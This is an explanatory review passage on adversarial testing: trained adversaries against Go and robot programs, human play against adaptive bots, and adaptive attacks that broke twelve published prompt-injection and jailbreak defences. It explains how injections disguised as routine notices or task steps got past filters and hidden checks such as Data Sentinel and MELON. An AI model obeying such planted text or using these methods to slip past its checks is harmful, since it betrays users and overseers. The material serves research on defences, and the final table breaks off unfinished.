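*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies local best response (LBR) to competitive Pokémon battles. One version of its agent broke even against fixed opponents, but LBR exploited it in every mode of play. Another version solves for an equilibrium. Within the part of the game it had solved, a best response gained an average of 0.0004, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, when the agent drew its moves from the full mixed strategy. When the agent always made the most probable move, the gain was 0.117.

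## Experiments with trained opponents in grid worlds, robot contests and Go

Local best response works in poker because the test program can go through every pair of cards its opponent might hold. Most games don't allow this, so researchers train an opponent instead. They freeze one player, the victim, and train a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it over many thousands of games.

Freezing the victim makes the adversary's problem much simpler. In a two-player game, the next position s′ depends on the current position s, the adversary's move a and the victim's move b. If the victim plays b with a fixed probability π(b | s), the adversary faces

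P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The victim is now part of the environment, so this is an ordinary one-player problem. The adversary can tackle it with reinforcement learning, which means trying moves and repeating the ones that lead to reward. The adversary's results, like those of local best response, give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

### Two boxes and a foe

An early experiment reversed these roles by having the agent learn while the opponent followed a fixed rule. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) describes a friend-or-foe grid world in which the agent enters one of three rooms and walks to one of two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In the first room, the reward's position is random. In the second, a friend predicts the agent's choice and puts the reward in that box. In the third, a foe puts it in the box the agent seems least likely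 to choose.

The friend and the foe both predict the agent's choice using a smoothed version of fictitious play. Each updates its estimate p of the chance that the agent goes left to βp + (1 − β) after the agent goes left and to βp after it goes right, where β is between 0 and 1. The agent should therefore keep choosing the same box with the friend and randomise with the foe.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, separately in each room. Rainbow estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore. No single action is best against the foe, so Rainbow learned to walk into the wall until a random move sent it left or right. This stopped working when the training schedule cut the share of random moves to 1%. A2C, which learns the probabilities of its actions directly, did almost as well as possible in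 all three rooms. The results leave out the worst quarter of the training runs, partly because A2C was unstable, so they overstate how reliably A2C learns.

The foe is predictable too. If p starts at one half, an agent that alternates between the boxes wins every round after the first, because the foe always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice. Neither algorithm could learn this pattern, because their networks had no memory of earlier rounds.

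Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a model of its opponent. They tested three learners on a version of the foe's room without the walking, where the right box pays 50 and the wrong one costs 50:

| Learner | What it assumes about the foe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | There is no foe | about −20 |
| Level 1 | The foe's recent choices show how often it uses each box | about 0 |
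| Level 2 | The foe is itself a level-1 learner | about 40 |

The level-2 learner keeps a second set of estimates for what each choice would be worth to the foe. It uses them to predict where the foe will put the reward, and goes there. The real foe doesn't learn this way, but the model is close enough to predict its choices. The foe never changes its rule, however often it loses, so the experiment doesn't test how a level-2 learner would do against an opponent that adapts to it.

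An agent can do worse with a more sophisticated model of its opponent. Gallego and colleagues' level-3 learner beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it assumed the opponent was more sophisticated. With only two boxes, one extra step of reasoning can reverse the choice. The researchers fixed this with a learner that tracks both kinds of opponent and shifts its belief towards whichever model has predicted more of the moves.

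A later revision of the paper measures the effect of this mistake in the game of Chicken. A player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets −2, but if both defect, each gets −4. The opponent was LOQA, a program designed to influence how its opponent learns, and it kept defecting. Gallego and colleagues' level-2 learner predicted that LOQA would back down, so it kept defecting too and got −4 a round. The learner with several models identified LOQA as a committed defector and gave way, getting −2 a round, the most any player can get against constant defection. The simpler level-1 learner also gave way.

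Even learners that track several opponent models need those models to be chosen in advance. They also need to see the opponent's actions and rewards after each round. Gallego and colleagues argue that logs and forensic traces usually provide this information in security work, but a defender can't learn from an intrusion that nobody detects.

### Robots that win lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used the frozen-victim design on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. Other researchers had already trained the victims for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. It could play against the victim freely but couldn't inspect the victim's network, and it was rewarded only for winning.

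In one contest, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary playing as the blocker won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over although the two never touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with constant values typical of the start of a game.

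| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does much worse against a normal blocker but becomes almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary's body is equally in the way whether or not the runner can see it, so the adversary must win through what the runner observes. An ideal Bayesian decision-maker never does worse on average for having more information, but the runner did because it had learned to respond to opponents that stood up and fought.

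Unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all, and both won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out, however, these opponents could win 30% to 50% of games, so a high win rate there is weaker evidence of a clever attack.

The attack was also less effective when the adversary had to stay on its feet. In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim observes 15 joint positions that the adversary can manipulate,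 instead of 24, but a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from almost 90% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker, and one trained against both still lost to the normal blocker about 9 percentage points more often than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first one had, but they had to trip the runner to do it, so retraining had apparently stopped adversaries from confusing the runner but left it physically vulnerable.

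### Beating KataGo

The robots were below human standard, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

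KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the network's internal weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

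A normal Go program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, but the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary starts with no knowledge of Go and would lose every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo. As it started winning, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

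Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules, though Go players might still call these wins a technicality. When the researchers gave KataGo a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

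They repeated the attack against the patched program. The new adversary took 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a different weakness, the cyclic attack. Its win rates depend on how much KataGo searches:

| KataGo's visits per move | With the passing rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% |

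The last two rates come from 50 games each, so they could easily be off by 10 percentage points. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits. It learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, and it loses to human amateurs.

### What KataGo misjudges

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo fails to save it, though it could. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless.

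KataGo's model includes every legal move, but its network misjudges the value of certain positions. This suggests that search helps because a deep enough search reaches the capture itself and doesn't have to rely on the network's estimate. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring. The network processed them similarly until its 26th layer, where a few signals diverged sharply.

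People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server unconnected with the project. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits.

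The adversary's strategy transferred to other programs better than the adversary itself, which won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. Pelrine didn't need those predictions to use the strategy. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

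### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. At first these made up only 0.08% of the starting positions, to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

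Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against the latest victim and training the victim against the latest attacker. The second was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

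They trained new attackers against all three:

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
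| Iterated training | Cyclic, from an attacker outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Iterated training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker from outside the series was highly effective when the victim used 512 visits but almost harmless at 4,096. The original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at 4,096 visits, so iterated training did protect against some attackers. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as its victim.

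In the gift attack, which isn't cyclic, the victim needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary can then revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves the rule forbids.

The vision transformer also has the cyclic weakness, so the convolutional network can't be its only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake, but they didn't test this directly.

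In iterated training, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained with, given a moderate amount of search. But attackers could beat it again by making small changes to the ring that make little difference to a human defender. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them, so a search for weaknesses that needs less computation might strengthen this defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, MADRID, which looks for situations where a program plays badly and does not need to train an adversary to find them.

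Defences are harder to design when there are more than two players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks an agent through neutral third parties. In one test, victims retrained with knowledge of the attack scored 0.44 when attacked and 0.82 when not. The paper also examines PATROL, a defence that treats training as a game between the victim and an attacker. Its theory assumes exactly two players with opposed interests, so it doesn't cover attacks through an unknown number of third parties.

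### Are such losses too rare to matter?

Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo after its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited these weaknesses before the researchers did. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games could reasonably say that the weaknesses hardly matter and aren't worth fixing if the fix makes the program play any worse.

That argument is fair as long as nobody is trying to beat the program. The flaw was rare in normal play because normal players had no reason to build the strange positions that expose it, but that changed once the attack became public. Suppose a program wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents and 10% against those who know an attack. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, the program still wins 98.9% overall, and its owner may not notice the problem. If one in ten knows it, the program wins 90.1%.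 If the program is playing for money, the opponents who know the attack will also be the most eager to play.

A better reason for doubt is that the attacks took a lot of computation to find. Training the cyclic adversary took over 2,200 days of processing on a single high-end graphics processor, plus unlimited practice against the victim. Few attackers would go to that much trouble to win at Go. But the attack only had to be found once, and Pelrine could then use it without repeating the training.

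Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The robot contests show that the problem isn't confined to Go, but the victims in those contests were much weaker players. Neither experiment measures how often highly skilled programs in other fields have comparable flaws.

### Victims that keep learning

Gleave and colleagues argue that freezing the victim is realistic, because engineers usually freeze a safety-critical system after testing it so that further learning can't introduce new faults. A successful attack on a frozen system should keep working. If the system keeps learning, the experiments show only that it has a weakness at one moment, not how long the weakness would last.

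A frozen victim repeats the same mistake thousands of times while the adversary practises, whereas a victim that is still learning might correct the mistake after a few losses, or happen to change enough that the attack no longer works. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo didn't work well against later ones, nor did the attack on the latest version work well against the early one.

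However, an attacker with a private copy of the victim can practise on the copy, so the real victim sees only the finished attack. The frozen-victim experiment then predicts the first game fairly well but may overstate the victim's losses in later ones. How quickly those losses fall depends on how much the victim learns from each defeat. A novice player can learn to resist the cyclic attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo was still losing to variants of it after more than a year of training on examples.

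*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses nearly the same mathematical formulation for attacking a victim with a fixed strategy and for training a victim that learns. The only difference is that in training, the victim also adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff. This can change the outcome greatly, though not always in the victim's favor, because an opponent who knows the victim's learning rule can sometimes steer what it learns.

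*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested victims that kept learning while under attack in small poker games. In one run, the victim's reward briefly rose from −0.30 to 1.0 because the adversary was still experimenting and played badly, then fell to −0.51. In a version of Leduc hold'em, the average reward fell from −0.06 before the attack to −1.9 after 25 rounds of adversary training. The results show that learning doesn't guarantee recovery. However, these adversaries could remove some of the victim's legal moves, which no ordinary opponent can do, so the results don't show how much damage an opponent could do within the rules.

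Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs by updating the victim while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. KataGo's successive versions approximated this slowly, since each had trained on attacks against earlier ones. Retrained attackers kept finding ways to win, but they could train against an unchanging version for as long as they needed. If the victim updated every day, a long training run would end with an attack on a version that was no longer in use.

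## Experiments and field data on people facing adaptive opponents

People keep learning while they play, so an opponent can't practise against an unchanging copy of them. But people find it hard to be unpredictable. When the best strategy is to choose at random, they tend to look for patterns in their opponent's moves and leave patterns in their own. Researchers have studied both habits with repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3.

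A pattern in a player's moves hurts the player only if the opponent exploits it. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites an experiment in which macaques playing against a computer that chose at random ended up making the same move over 90% of the time.

### Patterns people notice and miss

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven computer opponents. Each opponent followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and otherwise made one of the other two moves. A student who worked out the rule could win 90% of rounds, compared with 33% by guessing.

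Four of the bots based each move on only one earlier move. For example, one mostly cycled through rock, paper and scissors in order, and another mostly copied the student's last move. Two bots reacted to the last result. One of these repeated its move after a win. After a loss it switched to the move that beats its previous move, and after a tie it switched to the move that its previous move beats. The seventh bot had a separate rule for each of the nine combinations of the last result and its own previous change of move.

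| What the bot's next move depended on | Students' average win rate |
|---|---|
| One earlier move (four bots) | 59% to 67% |
| The last result (two bots) | 40% and 41% |
| The last result and its own previous change of move | 34% |

Students quickly learned to beat the first four bots. They began to exploit the two result-based bots only in the last 100 rounds. Even then they won reliably only after ties, so they had apparently learned one part of a three-part rule. They never did better than chance against the seventh bot.

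### Bots that look for patterns

In a second experiment, Brockbank and Vul had 192 students play 300 rounds against one of eight bots that tried to exploit them. Each bot counted how often the student had made each choice in a given situation, predicted the most frequent one and played the move that beats it. This is fictitious play with finer categories, and it shares fictitious play's weakness. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which reuses all 15 bots, notes that a player who tracks the bots' patterns can exploit all of them.

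The three most detailed bots kept 27 counts each. One of them recorded what the student played after each possible pair of previous moves by that student. All three won more rounds than they lost. Against two of them, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 students broke even or better. Of the three bots that kept nine counts, two roughly broke even and one lost. The two simplest bots kept only three counts each and lost to 17 of 21 and 22 of 26 students.

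One of the bots that broke even looked for win-stay, lose-shift, the habit of repeating a move that won and changing one that lost. Several earlier studies had reported this habit. The students may have dropped it once it hurt their results, or few of them may have had it. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, the habit was about as uncommon as unbiased play when people faced opponents they couldn't exploit.

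It's less clear how students beat the simplest bots. One tracked how the student's move related to the bot's own previous move. Brockbank and Vul simulated players who always made the same change from one round to the next, such as repeating their move. About 36% of these players finished 40 to 80 wins ahead, most of the others broke even, and about 10% lost every round. A simple habit can therefore beat this bot if the player abandons it when it fails. The real students relied on such habits more against this bot than against the one designed to punish those habits. The simulations don't explain their smaller success against the other three-count bot.

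People also fall into different patterns. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* found that a single predictor with a fixed memory length could beat most players but not all, and that the best predictor varied greatly from person to person. The program it describes runs several predictors at once and switches to whichever has recently done best.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

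Training an adversary takes far more games than any volunteer would play, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained theirs against a model of human players. They first collected people's choices in an ordinary version of a task and trained a neural network to predict each next choice from the person's history. They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer its choices. The trained adversary then faced new people, while the first network tracked each person's choices to estimate what they would do next.

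In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees either a happy face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay if chosen, and it tries to make the person prefer a target square. It must place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it can't make the target pay more often.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran simulations to see how the adversary does this. It begins by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the person has settled there, it places rewards behind the other square, where they are unlikely to be found. It then rewards the target only now and then, which is enough to keep the person there, and saves the rest of its rewards for when the person strays. Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward behind the square they had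 just left.

| Task | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 157 | 70% of choices on the target | 50% if people chose both equally |
| Press a key for common shapes, hold back for rare ones | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with the shapes in random order |
| Invest with a trustee who wants to earn the most | 209 | Trustee earned significantly more | A trustee who repaid random amounts |
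| Invest with a trustee who wants equal earnings | 155 | Significantly smaller gap in earnings | The same random trustee |

The adversary had a large effect on people's choices in the first task, but it may not have cost them any money compared with a simple strategy. Always choosing the target would earn exactly 25 rewards, as would always choosing the other square, and choosing at random would earn 25 on average.

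In the second task, the adversary was oblivious and controlled only the order of the shapes. It mostly moved the rare shapes towards the end of the 350 trials, when people make more mistakes. The group facing the adversary made 23% more errors than the other group, but Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

In each of the third task's ten rounds, the person receives 20 units and invests some of them with a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to pay back. The adversary whose goal was to earn the most repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The adversary whose goal was equal earnings used the same method to get people to invest more, then shared the proceeds.

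The adversary's success depends on how well the first network predicts its victim. In the first task, the adversary got the network to choose the target 76% of the time and real people to choose it 70% of the time. An adversary trained on people reached only 55% against a Q-learner, and one trained on Q-learners reached 58% against the model of people. The method also assumes that people respond to manipulation much as they responded to the ordinary task. If this is wrong, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the network on people's responses to the adversary.

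### Language models as players

Language models seem to share some habits with people. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six language models played rock, paper, scissors against each other and themselves, with 50 rounds per pairing. The player's next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 language-model runs and for 36 of 90 people. This dependence is a sign that an opponent could exploit the player, but it doesn't measure how much the opponent could win.

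*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) uses a language-model agent to study why people miss patterns. The agent played Brockbank and Vul's games by proposing explanations of the bot's behaviour and testing them. Some of its explanations resembled those students wrote down, such as that the bot was cycling through the moves. The agent also sometimes concluded that its opponent was choosing at random with equal probabilities, which none of the bots did, and a player who believes this has no reason to keep looking for the pattern.

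Manipulating a language-model agent may not require a trained adversary. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that defaults, recommendations and highlighted options affected language-model agents differently from people, and that mild changes in how options were presented could dominate an agent's choices. Showing the agents examples of better behaviour did little to remove this sensitivity. The tasks had no opponent, but someone who controls a web page could exploit the same sensitivity by choosing the default.

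### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have years of practice at being unpredictable and a lot of money at stake. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, analysed about 3,000 first serves from ten major men's tennis matches. They treated each point as a game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver leans left or right. Their invented example gives these chances that the server wins the point:

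| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points whether serving left or right. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points serving left and 61% serving right, and so should always serve left. Equal win rates are therefore evidence that the *receiver* is mixing correctly. To test the server, Walker and Wooders checked whether the order of the serves looked random.

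In "Minimax Play at Wimbledon", Mark Walker and John Wooders split tennis serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. They ran the same tests on these groups and on data from Barry O'Neill's laboratory card game, in which 50 people played 105 rounds each for a nickel a round. About 5% of the tests should fail by chance alone.

| Test | Tennis | O'Neill's card game |
|---|---|---|
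| Win rates differ between choices | 1 of 40 | 10 of 50 |
| Order of choices isn't random | 5 of 40 | 15 of 50 |

The tennis players' win rates fit the equilibrium prediction well. Their serves fit it less well, because they switched direction too often to be random, as people usually do when they try to produce a random sequence.

*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that soccer players passed both tests when taking penalty kicks. *Data*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simplified table of his results from 1,417 kicks. Kickers scored 58% of the time when both they and the goalkeeper went left, 70% when both went right, and 93% or 95% when they went different ways. With those payoffs, the kicker should go left 38% of the time and the goalkeeper 42%, and about 80% of kicks would then score.

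These samples were small, so they might have missed modest departures from equilibrium. The soccer data also combine each kicker's shots against different goalkeepers, even though the right mixture depends on both players. Gauriot, Page and Wooders therefore tested nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 tennis matches in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (2023). Men's win rates still fitted equilibrium. Women's fitted less well, but only because of matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have more reason to learn the right mixture because the serve matters more in men's tennis, where 8.7% of first serves are aces, compared with 4.4% in women's.

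### How much the remaining patterns matter

Gauriot and colleagues' study of tennis shows that both men and women vary the direction of their serves in partly predictable sequences, though higher-ranked men do so less. Hsu, Huang and Tang, who reported in 2007 that serve direction was random, had a much smaller sample.

A receiver would gain little from this. In the example above, the server should aim left 53% of the time. Suppose that share falls to 48% right after a serve to the left and rises to 59% right after one to the right. A receiver who knew this and leaned accordingly would win only about 1.2 more points per 100 serves. He would also struggle to detect the pattern, because each group in Walker and Wooders's data has only about 75 serves, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

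Servers who switch direction more often than chance would predict may be playing correctly, because a receiver might return the ball better when it comes to the same place twice in a row.

Other professionals stray further from equilibrium play, despite high stakes and long experience. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers appeared to throw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between choices too often. By a rough calculation, correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a season and a football team more than half a game.

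### From the field to the laboratory

If professionals learn a general skill of being unpredictable, they should also be unpredictable in unfamiliar games. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) gave professional soccer players an abstract laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and in random order, while college students didn't.

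This result is in doubt. Gauriot and colleagues report that in 2010 Levitt, List and Reiley failed to replicate it and Wooders argued that the original data don't fit equilibrium. Even if the result is right, people may not need a sporting career to play close to equilibrium. In *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, Okano (2014) revisited his earlier experiment, in which teams of two students also did so.

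Laboratory games can isolate a weakness because the researcher knows the opponent's rule exactly and can change one part at a time. They are worse at measuring how much the weakness would hurt someone who was trying hard. In O'Neill's game, losing five extra rounds because of a habit cost a player 25 cents. The students in Brockbank and Vul's experiment earned course credit and spent an average of 2.3 seconds on each round, so they might have found more of the patterns with more time and a reason to use it.

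The length of the game also matters. If Brockbank and Vul had stopped after 200 rounds, they would have concluded that students couldn't exploit the result-based bots at all. In Dezfouli and colleagues' task with two squares, the short game helped the adversary, because people had only about 100 choices in which to notice that the rewards depended on their earlier choices.

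## Adaptive tests of defences for classifiers and language-model agents

Engineers who build a defence for an AI system usually test it on a collection of known attacks. Such a test has the same flaw as ranking poker programs by their matches against one another, because nobody in it is looking for this particular defence's mistakes. Write s(a, d) for the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. A fixed test estimates the average of s(a, d) over the attacks in the collection, but an attacker who can study the defence is looking for

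max_a s(a, d)

The maximum is never below the average. It can stay high while the average falls, because the engineers adjust d until it stops the attacks they have, and those adjustments may not stop others.

Many attackers can also try more than once. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 rewordings of an attack. A test that tries one wording per target gives an attack success rate of about 0.1%. If each wording has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

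An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence and adjusts it according to how the defence responds. Like local best response in poker, the attack gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable the defence is.

Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabel it, and many teams published defences against this. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many of these defences seemed highly robust against fixed attacks but broke in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already run their own adaptive tests. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on the effort put into the attack, and designers may not try hard enough to break their own work.

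### Twelve defences for language models

A language-model agent reads material such as emails and web pages, and uses tools to take actions such as sending messages or moving money. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in that material to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. People have planted such text on the live web. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has prohibited.

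Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

All their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. They ran the loop in four ways:

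- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to the text should help. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model gets five tries per session, sees how the defended system responds, and trains on the results of many sessions. It could also read the method section of the paper that introduced the defence.
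- **Search.** One language model rewrites the best earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10.
- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, which combined different models, tasks and defences. They could watch each step the agent took.

These are the best results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | Family | Attack success rate |
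|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filtering | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |

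Each family makes a different fixed assumption. Spotlighting labels text by where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. But an attacker can make an injection look like a necessary part of the user's task, and then reminding the model of the task doesn't help. RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised against earlier jailbreaks, so it assumes that later ones will be similar.

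Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks, on the assumption that resistance to those examples will carry over to new attacks. The results for MetaSecAlign are the clearest evidence that it didn't, since the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Filters rely on the assumption that attacks look different from ordinary text. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate messages.

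The hidden checks depend on the attacker being unable to pass a test he doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the word. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker found text that passed this check and still changed the model's task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with a full description of it, so keeping the design secret would have given only modest protection.

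The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks across defences. The attackers also had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, access to the detector's confidence score. The tests show that someone can break these defences, but not how hard that would be in practice.

The contest results have a similar limit. Participants beat every challenge, and on a subset that allowed a comparison, they succeeded in all scenarios while the search attack succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people took part, and a challenge counted as beaten if any one of them solved it. A typical participant may well have done worse than the search attack.

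Attackers can succeed far more often simply by trying repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 4.7% would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates rose more slowly, evidently because some targets were much harder than others, but a test with one attempt would still have understated the risk from an attacker with a hundred attempts by a factor of 13.

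### An attacker with little information

Ma and colleagues point out that the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study are hard to repeat because people often helped to produce them. Their own tool, AutoDojo, runs automatically and uses much less information. It isn't told which defence is running and receives only the result of each injection, success or failure. A language model uses the record of earlier attempts to identify likely reasons they failed and writes a new injection, six times per target. The same injection has to work on agents carrying out different requests.

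AutoDojo builds on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used for most of the injection defences. It consists of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and office chat, and its own injections never change. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, four of the defences gave these results:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
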